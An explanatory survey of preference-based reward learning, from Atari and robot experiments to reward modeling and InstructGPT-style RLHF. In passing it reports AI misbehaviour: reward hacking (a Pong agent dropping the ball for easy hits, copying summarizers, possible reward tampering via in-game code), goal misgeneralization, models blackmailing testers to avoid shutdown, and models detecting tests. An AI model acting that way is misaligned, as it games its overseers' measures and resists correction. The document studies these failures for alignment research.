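In 2017 it was unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 to write one from a description of the task and the simulator, and the Hopper trained on it did a backflip in all 100 test runs. So the backflip is no longer a good example of a goal that is too hard to write down. But people still had to watch the videos to see whether the code worked. The instruction to make the Ant lie down didn't specify which way up, and the program got this right only after a person had watched the result and corrected it.

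### What the feedback cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari agent took about a day to train on a machine rented for around $25. Providing five thousand labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels much further would save little, because the computing already cost about as much as the labor.

The labor was this cheap because people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. The estimate also assumes that each judgment takes a few seconds and needs no expertise. It would be much higher for a task that takes an engineer ten minutes to judge.

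### Which parts of the method mattered?

The team removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time and retrained it with synthetic feedback to see which parts mattered. The agent performed much worse when all the comparisons were collected before training started, because the reward model then had no training data on the agent's later behavior.

Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit in Atari from choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed, a method that had not always beaten random choice in 2017 either. They went back to random pairs and a single reward model, which also made updates faster. But when Lee and colleagues tested several ways of choosing pairs on a simulated four-legged walker, picking uncertain ones worked best, even though more of those pairs turned out to be ties. The value of choosing pairs by uncertainty therefore seems to depend on the task. Lee and colleagues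 also found that asking more questions early in training, as the 2017 system did, made little difference in most of their tasks.

The 2017 team also tried using one reward model instead of three, and removing the penalty on large network weights. They published learning curves for both changes but drew no general conclusion from them. Ibarz and colleagues got good results with one reward model, which suggests that the other two are not essential.

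Finally, the team replaced comparisons with scores. A program supplied the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it. On the robots this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the totals varied so much in size. In Atari, where the system reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The robot results show that comparisons can work better than scores even when the scores contain no errors. Because the scores came from a program, the experiment doesn't test whether people are more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

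### Adding demonstrations

An untrained agent's clips give a person little to compare, and comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour. To address these weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone, Ibarz and colleagues started with recordings of an expert game tester, using three to nine episodes per game.

The agent first learned to imitate the expert. People or a program then compared clips of its play, and the agent trained on a reward model learned from those comparisons. During this training, a second term in the agent's loss kept favoring the expert's actions. In some runs the system also generated labels automatically by marking clips of the expert as better than clips of the early agent. The system requested between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons per game.

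With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The table gives average game scores for the expert and for two agents that had the demonstrations. One agent trained on the true reward, and the other on a reward model learned from 6,800 synthetic comparisons plus automatic labels.

| Game | Expert | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
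| Beamrider | 16,204 | 5,170 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 310 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,930 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 11 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 21,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues call the results in Pong and Enduro superhuman, meaning better than this one expert. The expert was not good at Pong, losing by eight points on average. Still, a perfect imitator would also have lost by eight points, whereas the agent won by 19.

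In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. Rewards are so rare in these games that most pairs of clips contain none, so the synthetic judge scores them as ties. Demonstrations help by taking the agent to places where clips do contain rewards and can be compared. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped a lot. In Private Eye, however, adding comparisons to the demonstrations made the agent worse than pure imitation unless the system also used the automatic labels.

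Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Q*bert, demonstrations plus about 1,100 comparisons gave better results than 6,800 comparisons alone. Enduro was the exception because the agent soon drove better than the expert, and continuing to favor the expert's actions limited its performance.

### Why human labels helped in some games and hurt in others

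Raters shape the reward when they give credit for steps toward the goal, even if they weren't asked to. This helped in Ant and Enduro, and Ibarz and colleagues think it also explains why human labels beat synthetic ones in Beamrider. Human labels did better in no other game in their study, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The learned reward therefore sometimes encouraged the agent to drop the ball, because the game then restarts with an easy hit. Potential-based reward shaping, which never changes the best policy, would have to take back the reward for earlier hits once the agent drops the ball, but people comparing two short clips don't make that deduction.

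In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters punished the agent for dying, although the game's own score has no penalty for it, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant to encourage it, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeats a fruitless behavior because the reward model keeps rewarding it. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were also simply mistakes, which did little harm in most games but worsened performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

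Shaping seems to be safe when the agent can't earn reward for an intermediate step without also getting closer to the goal. The simulated Ant can walk while staying upright, and it earns more reward by walking faster. But a Pong player rewarded for hitting the ball can keep collecting easy hits forever instead of trying to win.

Human labels may also shape the reward more systematically. If people judge clips by regret, the reward model learns the *optimal advantage*, which is the negative regret of a single action. An agent with this reward doesn't need to plan ahead, because the action with the highest immediate reward is always the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explores this as a possible reason the summed-reward model works so well in practice despite describing people poorly. The explanation requires raters to recognize the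 best action, which the raters in Pong apparently did not.

### How far the evidence goes

Each result with human feedback in the 2017 experiments comes from a single training run, while the results with synthetic feedback are averages of three to five runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from run to run, so a modest difference between human and synthetic feedback could be due to chance. In two of the eight robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the human feedback because time was short.

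In most of the other experiments, including all the tests of individual parts and most of the 2018 runs, a program compared the clips in place of people. It judged them the way the reward model assumes people do. These runs show that a few thousand comparisons contain enough information to learn from if the judge is as reliable as the program.

The tasks also had known reward functions, and whoever wrote the instructions knew what good performance was. For Hopper, raters had to check which robot moved further to the right and, if that was close, which one was higher. They were applying a rule that somebody had already worked out, but someone who wants a clean kitchen has no such rule to give them. Only the three new behaviors come close to that situation, and for those the researchers both gave the feedback and judged the results.

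### Later work on simulated agents

Lee and colleagues left real people out of their 2021 benchmark because human feedback is slow to collect and an agent can't be graded against a person's true reward function, which is unknown. They compared an updated version of the 2017 method with PEBBLE, a newer algorithm. Before asking for feedback, a PEBBLE agent practices reaching as many different situations as it can, which provides varied early clips without demonstrations. It also reuses its old experience, recalculating the rewards whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most tasks, especially with robot arms.

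Synthetic judges are still common. *SENIOR* (2025), which proposes a new way to select clips, used one for six simulated robot-arm tasks before moving to a physical robot. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) included human data, but only 100 or 200 comparisons per dataset. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the human labeler with a model that can interpret images.

In studies that compare preference labels from people with labels from a program, agents usually do slightly worse with the human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with a program's labels and 75.5 with human ones across seven datasets of recorded behavior. Most of the gap comes from a simulated walking robot, whose score on one dataset fell from 108 to 91. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025),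 five volunteers gave 400 comparisons to teach a simulated arm to open a window. PEBBLE struggled with so few comparisons, while a method that started from a rough hand-written reward and learned a correction to it did better. However, the volunteers were shown each clip's total reward as a reference, so their judgments weren't fully independent of it.

Language models have reduced the number of comparisons much further. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 write six reward functions at a time and trained an agent on each. A judge picked the best and worst of the six agents' videos, and GPT-4 used those choices to write the next six functions. After five rounds, or 49 comparisons, the agents beat PEBBLE and two similar methods on seven of nine simulated tasks and tied on the two easiest, although those methods used 15,000 comparisons.

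Most of that advantage came from GPT-4's prior knowledge. The best of thirty reward functions it wrote without feedback also beat the older methods on those seven tasks. Feedback added a smaller gain. For example, it raised the Ant's score from 9.4 to 12.0 with a synthetic judge and to 11.1 with human volunteers. Each comparison also took far more computation and time than in 2017, since every video required a full training run and the volunteers waited hours between rounds.

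Human judgment mattered more when the task was to make a humanoid robot jump like a person. The agents often got the robot off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other, which looks nothing like a human jump. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but failed to take off. Over later rounds, this attempt developed into a proper jump, and 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred it to the best jump produced without feedback. The same kind of shaping failed in Montezuma's Revenge, but here the volunteer could see the results of each choice and adjust.

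### From simulation to real robots

A physical robot can't practice for thousands of hours, so recent systems usually start from demonstrations and use human feedback to improve on them. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, taught a robot arm to peel vegetables and fruit this way, starting from 50 to 200 recorded strokes. Feedback improved its performance by up to 40%, though each measured improvement rests on only five trials. The feedback consisted of scores rather than comparisons, and a single expert gave every score on a fixed scale, which avoids some of the inconsistency that worried the 2017 team. *OHP-RL* (2026) needs no separate rating session, because it treats a person's corrections during practice as statements of preference.

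Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, had people compare pairs of videos using criteria they named themselves. If one robot serves toast with its fingers and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, a person can prefer the first for completing the task and the second for hygiene, instead of choosing an overall winner. For the toast task, 295 pairs of videos produced more than 1,477 such judgments. Across four tasks on a real robot, the method beat the next-best alternative by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 trials per method and task. In a simulated task of rearranging objects, its lead over ordinary comparisons was smaller, at 84% to 79%, and within the margin of error.

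Other researchers want one reward model that works for many robots, so that nobody has to collect new feedback for each task. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot. They generated the comparisons automatically, for example by ranking a successful attempt above a failed one, or a normal video above one that runs partly backward. Robots that learned with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those that learned with the best alternatives. *CriticHack* (2026) tested Robometer on a real arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training with Robometer's reward raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but the arm failed by acting on the wrong object more often than when it was trained with a simple reward for completing the task.

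## What must be true for a learned reward to align an agent with its user?

Most of the tasks so far, such as landing a backflip or opening a drawer, are easy for a person to judge. In 2018 Leike and colleagues asked what it would take for the same method to train agents that write software or run a business. They called their answer a research direction and stressed that it might fail. They based it on two assumptions and listed five challenges, so we can check how it has held up.

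### Separating the goal from the behavior

Reward modeling splits the problem in two. The reward model learns what to achieve, and the policy learns how to achieve it.

Separating the reward model from the RL algorithm makes failures easier to trace. Suppose the table robot sweeps the plates onto the floor. If the reward model scores that clip highly, it has learned the wrong goal and needs more feedback. If it gives the clip a low score, the goal is fine and the RL algorithm has failed to find better behavior. Engineers can also improve one part without changing the other, as Ibarz and colleagues did when they used a different RL algorithm for Atari. Because RL handles credit assignment, the user only has to judge results.

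Leike and colleagues wanted a solution to be scalable, economical and pragmatic. A scalable method keeps working when agents become better than people at a task. They expected reward modeling to scale because users can judge results they couldn't produce themselves. An economical method makes aligned agents as cheap and capable as any others, so that developers have no reason to build unaligned ones. For this they counted on progress in supervised learning, which improves the reward model, and in RL, which improves the policy.

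"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" calls for a pragmatic method, which doesn't have to solve every safety problem, just as physicists know enough to fly to the moon without having unified gravity with the other forces. The aim is to be confident that new systems are more aligned than current ones. That is a modest standard, because a new agent can be better aligned than the last one and still do more damage if it is much more powerful.

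### Can a reward model learn what the user wants?

The first assumption is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Leike and colleagues argue that most people manage to learn what others want, even though the concepts involved are fuzzy. Machine learning systems can also learn fuzzy concepts. For example, a network can learn to distinguish cats from dogs using labeled pictures, without anyone defining a cat.

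Learning a reward differs from learning to classify pictures of cats because RL searches for whatever behavior the reward model scores highly, while ordinary cat pictures aren't chosen to fool the classifier. The accuracy a reward model needs therefore depends on the agent, and a model that is good enough for a weak agent may be too crude for a strong one. The assumption that a reward model can be made sufficiently accurate is also hard to refute, because it presupposes a large enough network and the right training algorithm, and any failure could be blamed on one of those.

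Still, language models have provided some evidence in its favor. Leike and colleagues speculated that agents might be easier to align once they had learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation for other reasons, because the user would only have to point to a concept instead of teaching it. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing before they get any feedback. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 paper, reports that simple interventions now change their behavior very effectively. For example, most of the early models trained with a lot of RL blackmailed people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some example answers, RL tasks and synthetic data for the reward model, and this behavior fell to essentially zero.

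Leike and colleagues also gave a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. Let $H$ be the set of all histories, or records of observations and actions, in which the agent behaves as intended. In these histories it doesn't resist its off switch, cause unrelated damage, cheat when nobody is watching, escape its containment or create unaligned agents to help it. Now reward the agent every few steps according to its history $h$ so far:

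$$r(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that maximizes this reward will stay within $H$. So if aligned behavior is possible, some reward function leads to it. (Strictly, some policy must be able to stay within $H$ for certain. If even the best robot occasionally drops a plate through bad luck, no reward function can rule that out.)

The proof settles little, because writing down this reward function requires first knowing which histories are aligned, which was the original problem. The same argument would show that a reward function exists for writing great novels. No one could store $H$ as a list either, since an agent with ten possible actions has $10^{100}$ ways to act over just 100 steps.

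In practice, a network has to be able to represent the function, learn it from a practical number of judgments and apply it correctly to histories that nobody has judged. RL then has to find behavior close enough to $H$. Leike and colleagues list all these conditions. Even the first condition can fail. The 2017 reward model scores one observation and action at a time, so it can't represent a rule about something that happened earlier unless the observation still shows it.

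### Is judging easier than doing?

The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior. "Easier" could mean that evaluation takes less work or fewer insights. The method can't scale unless this assumption holds.

Leike and colleagues point out that yes-or-no questions are an exception. An agent can answer "yes" with no effort, but the user can't tell whether that is right without working out the answer. They reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to come up with.

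A recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A bare "yes" to whether it is true would have been worthless. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the AI model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because programs checked the steps, people mainly had to confirm that the statement being proved was the Riemann hypothesis. That statement is tiny compared with the proof, and experts had already vetted it.

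How easy an answer is to judge also depends on what the user wanted. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own computer checks found no errors. He also started a guide for human readers, but its 265-page second draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. A user who wanted to understand the answer therefore had to wait longer than one who only wanted it to be correct, who could have it within a day.

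Most explanations can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with unlimited time. They also note that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and that people may rate them more highly for it. So an explanation helps only if the user can check it, and otherwise may make a wrong answer more convincing.

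*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested a version of the assumption on difficult, open-ended mathematics. Three language models wrote solutions, human annotators marked each step as right or wrong, and the models then marked their own steps. The share of steps a model marked correctly was consistently higher than the share it had got right, with exceptions on only a few problems. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two shares would be equal for a model that simply approved every step. The result shows only that the models did better than that.

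The advantage of checking answers over producing them may also be smaller for plain facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a language model was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them, though it expresses doubt that the advantage is absent there. A smaller advantage would make sense, because someone who doesn't know when a battle took place has no steps to check in the answer "1632" and has to look it up.

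### Five challenges and the proposed remedies

Even if both assumptions hold, the method can fail in practice. Leike and colleagues describe five challenges and ten possible remedies, most of which address more than one challenge.

| Challenge | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Online feedback, existing data, hierarchical feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
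| Feedback distribution | Online feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
| Reward hacking | Online feedback, feedback on hypothetical outcomes, model-based RL, side-constraints, adversarial training |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Feedback on hypothetical outcomes, model-based RL, side-constraints, adversarial training |
| Reward-result gap | Adversarial training, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |

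**Amount of feedback.** With unlimited judgments of the right kind, even a lookup table could learn the correct reward, but in practice a realistic amount must be enough. One remedy is to use existing data. Leike and colleagues estimated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long in the Internet Movie Database, some 500,000 hours of video, would cost about $50 million. Another is to collect feedback at several levels, so that a person training an agent to write novels could judge spelling and tone in short passages and the plot separately. Users could also give feedback in ordinary language, which conveys more than a choice between two clips.

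**Feedback distribution.** A reward model is reliable only for situations similar to those in its training data, but it must also be right about situations the agent has never encountered, so that it steers the agent toward the good ones and away from the bad ones. Online feedback, which people give on the agent's current behavior during training, helps the reward model stay accurate as that behavior changes. However, Casper and colleagues explain that if the reward model underrates some behavior, the agent stops doing it, so people no longer see it and can't correct the error.

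The reward a network predicts for unfamiliar situations also depends on its *inductive bias*, the assumptions built into its design. For example, many networks extend their predictions in straight lines far from the training data, so an extreme situation can get a reward that is far too high or too low.

In reward hacking, an agent can exploit mistakes in the reward model, which Leike and colleagues call reward gaming, or interfere with the process that produces the reward, which they call reward tampering. They considered gaming possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling. Better feedback can reduce gaming, but preventing tampering requires secure software. A player of Super Mario World, for instance, can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could write itself a higher score.

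In *adversarial training*, another agent searches for behavior that the reward model scores too highly, and the user's corrections go into the training data. In *model-based RL*, which could help against tampering, the agent learns to predict the results of its actions and chooses a plan by scoring the predicted future with its current reward model. Rewriting the reward model would not raise a plan's score, because the current model still does the scoring.

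An agent in the real world has to learn that some outcomes are unacceptable without causing them. In a simulation, an agent can crash a thousand times and start again, but a real cooking robot must never use a poisonous ingredient, even once to find out that it is bad.

An agent may behave badly even when its reward is right. Leike and colleagues define the **reward-result gap** as the difference between the reward model and the reward function the agent seems to be maximizing, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning could recover. The gap can arise because rewards are too rare, the agent explores too little, or its surroundings change. One response is to adapt the reward to the agent's weaknesses, for instance by steering the agent well clear of danger. The best reward for training may therefore differ from an exact statement of what the user wants.

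*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a version of this gap called *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. In one experiment, an agent got rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so it always made sense to pick up another key. In the test there were more keys than boxes, but the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. The reward was correct throughout, and watching the agent during training wouldn't have revealed the problem, because an agent pursuing keys would have behaved much like one pursuing open boxes.

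### Preventing harm before it happens

Three of the remedies deserve a closer look because they are meant to stop an agent before it makes a costly mistake.

The most direct is feedback on hypothetical outcomes. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a system that imagines trajectories and asks the user about them. It first learns from recorded behavior how the environment works. It then searches for a trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

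$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful the user's answer would be and $p$ how realistic the trajectory is. A small $\lambda$ allows strange scenes that the user may not understand, while a large one keeps the system close to what it has already seen.

The system uses four versions of $J$ to find trajectories on which several reward models disagree, trajectories with a high predicted reward, trajectories with a low predicted reward, and trajectories unlike any it has asked about. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Trajectories with a high predicted reward expose reward hacking. If the reward model predicts a high reward for a trajectory that the user calls unsafe, the user can correct the model before any agent acts on it.

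In a simple navigation task, the resulting agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. But a program simulated the user, and the system learned how the environment works from random behavior, which would be dangerous in a real kitchen. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe expert demonstrations instead. Leike and colleagues had already worried that imagined videos might leave out important details, and thought describing outcomes in words might be more practical.

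*Side-constraints* block an action instead of penalizing it. With a penalty, a robot that loses 100 points for breaking a plate but gains 150 for rushing will rush and break the plate. No reward can outweigh a block. But the user has to know which actions could lead to disaster, and may need help identifying them for a complicated task.

*Uncertainty estimates* show when a reward model's scores are unreliable. They can help choose which questions to ask, as in the 2017 system, and make the agent more careful. Suppose three reward models give a new cleaning fluid scores of 5, 5 and −40. The robot can leave the bottle alone or ask, rather than go with the majority. This works only if the models' scores differ when they are wrong, and in 2018 neural networks often gave wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

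### How could anyone know that it worked?

An agent that behaves well in training may be aligned or may not yet have met the situation in which it fails. Leike and colleagues suggest five ways to build trust:

- Design choices can make an agent easier to check. One part of it could write a plan that people can read and approve, and another part could carry it out.
- Testing can use new situations, including ones that an opponent has designed to cause failures.
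- Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a network.
- Formal verification tries to prove that a network has some property, such as never resisting its off switch.
- Theoretical guarantees would show in advance that a training method works. None existed for the usual deep networks.

Leike and colleagues hoped that such evidence could lead to *safety certificates* that would convince outsiders, such as a score on a secret test or a proof that a computer can check. But a proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for "causes no unwanted side effects". They suggest learning the statement from feedback too, in which case the proof is only as good as what the system has learned.

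Testing has become the main source of evidence. *Alignment is not solved* describes automated audits, in which one AI puts another into a difficult scenario and tries to make it misbehave, and a third judges the result. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. One problem is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made its model Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to detect tests, the model detected them less often and was less misaligned.

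Casper and colleagues adopt the five suggestions and recommend using several safeguards at once, so that one can catch what another misses. They say this may be difficult because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods. They also want companies to disclose how they chose their raters, what kind of feedback they collected and how they tested the reward model.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

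Five years after the 2018 proposal, Casper and colleagues reviewed the problems of RLHF and classified them as tractable or fundamental. Better methods could solve a tractable problem within RLHF, while solving a fundamental one would take something other than RLHF, though they admit that the line between the two is blurry.

They consider careless mistakes by raters tractable, along with unstable RL training and the shifts that occur when the reward model and the policy train together. But they see fundamental problems with both 2018 assumptions. A person's values are hard to capture in a reward function because they depend on context and change over time, and people can't judge difficult tasks well even with perfect information and plenty of time. Their list of fundamental problems also includes reward hacking and goal misgeneralization.

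Leike and colleagues were more hopeful, writing that a better reward model could in principle solve reward gaming. A perfect reward model would indeed leave nothing to exploit, but Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can get one from human approval, because people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. The two groups disagree partly about whether AI systems that help people judge can solve this problem. Casper and colleagues think such systems can help but can't be a complete solution, since someone has to make sure that those systems are aligned.

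Some of the problems listed as fundamental are not specific to RLHF. For example, any method that learns from people on a limited budget faces a trade-off between the cost and the quality of feedback.

Leike and colleagues, who limited the problem to one agent and one user, argue that the method works with any ethical outlook, given enough feedback. But a company that trains one model for millions of people has to combine their preferences. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which raters agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. A single reward model treats such disagreement as noise and so favors the majority's preferences, a problem that *Position* (2025) also describes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) still lists whose preferences should govern an agent as an open question.

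### What has become easier since 2018?

The need for large amounts of feedback has eased the most. Training on existing text, one of the 2018 remedies, gives language models most of the concepts they need. Researchers also learn more from each judgment. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the language model continually and used uncertainty estimates to choose which answers to compare. Another reward model judged the answers in place of people. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. They extrapolate that the advantage will grow to a factor of 1,000 with a million comparisons.

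The same experiment suggests that online feedback also helps with the feedback distribution, at least for single answers. Syed and colleagues conclude that RLHF has the strongest record of the current methods, but that reward models trained on short exchanges may not generalize to agents that work on longer tasks.

Developers have also become better at preventing unacceptable outcomes that they can foresee and recognize, as the blackmail tests show. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Leike was more optimistic than ever, but he reports little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, even though his team spent much of 2025 on them. He also says that aligning models whose actions people can't understand is an unsolved problem.

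*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, draws a more worrying conclusion from similar evidence. It agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but argues that they have been easy to correct because people could still read what they did and see what was wrong. On this view, neither the second assumption nor the reward-result gap has been seriously tested yet, since the misaligned models so far have been bad at hiding their misalignment.

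Leike argues that people only need to build an AI that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align a superhuman AI themselves. They can still check this AI's work because it is in their own field. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports the plan but warns against relying on it, because making this AI trustworthy may require solving some of the hard problems it is supposed to work on.

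## How are language models and their agents trained on preferences?

The 2017 method can be applied to text because writing is also a sequence of actions. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its observation is the text so far, beginning with the user's request, or *prompt*. Its action is the next token, and its policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.

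Unlike the Atari agents, which began by pressing buttons at random, a language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, in a stage called pretraining. Its first attempts are therefore good enough to be worth comparing. But pretraining teaches it to continue text rather than to help people, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as a list on a web page would. Further training on a flawed reward can also ruin its existing ability to write sensibly.

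### From cheerful stories to written instructions

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried the method at OpenAI on GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). People read an excerpt from a book and picked the best of four continuations. Offering four instead of two made better use of the time spent reading. The team used 5,000 choices to train the model to write in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Raters preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices instead made almost no difference.

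Summaries were harder. After training on 60,000 human choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text and skipped irrelevant opening remarks. Ziegler and colleagues call them "smart copiers". Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to a copy of the article's first three sentences. The raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are rarely inaccurate. Some raters also seem to have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with the raters on only 46% of the four-way choices, compared with 25% for guessing and about 60% for the researchers' agreement with one another.

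For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking whether they agreed with the researchers. When comparing two summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the largest feedback-trained model's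 summaries about 65% of the time.

The two teams also collected feedback differently. Ziegler and colleagues found that, 71% of the time, raters preferred Reddit summaries from a model trained with online feedback to those from a model trained on choices collected in advance. They found no such difference on the style tasks. Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless switched to collecting feedback in large batches, retraining their models between batches, to help improve the quality of the judgments.

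Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the task from summaries to almost anything customers typed into OpenAI's test page, such as requests for stories, ideas or rewritten paragraphs. They called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That share fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt was designed to make it follow instructions, so some of the gain came from getting the model to recognize an instruction. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers that should have relied only on a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question.

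These preferences come from about 40 contractors, who had to guess what the customer who wrote each prompt had wanted. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the judgments of some contractors, the models predicted those contractors' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the other contractors' preferences with 69.6% accuracy. The models had therefore learned more than individual quirks, but all the contractors had passed the same screening test, so the result may not extend to other people.

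### The standard pipeline

InstructGPT's training had three steps, which became the standard form of RLHF:

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The reward model started as a copy of a language model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number, and it learned from the pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss.
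3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a policy gradient algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the model to score higher. This step needed no human labels.

A team can repeat the last two steps with comparisons of the newest model's answers, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from models that had only been through the first step.

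Reinforcement learning could push the model toward strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that the first step produced, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big].$$

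Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward model's score and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The penalty is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues use it to keep the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on and to stop the trained model from giving the same answer every time. In the cheerful stories, raters judged only the style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

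For each prompt, the best possible policy has a simple form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that does the rescaling.

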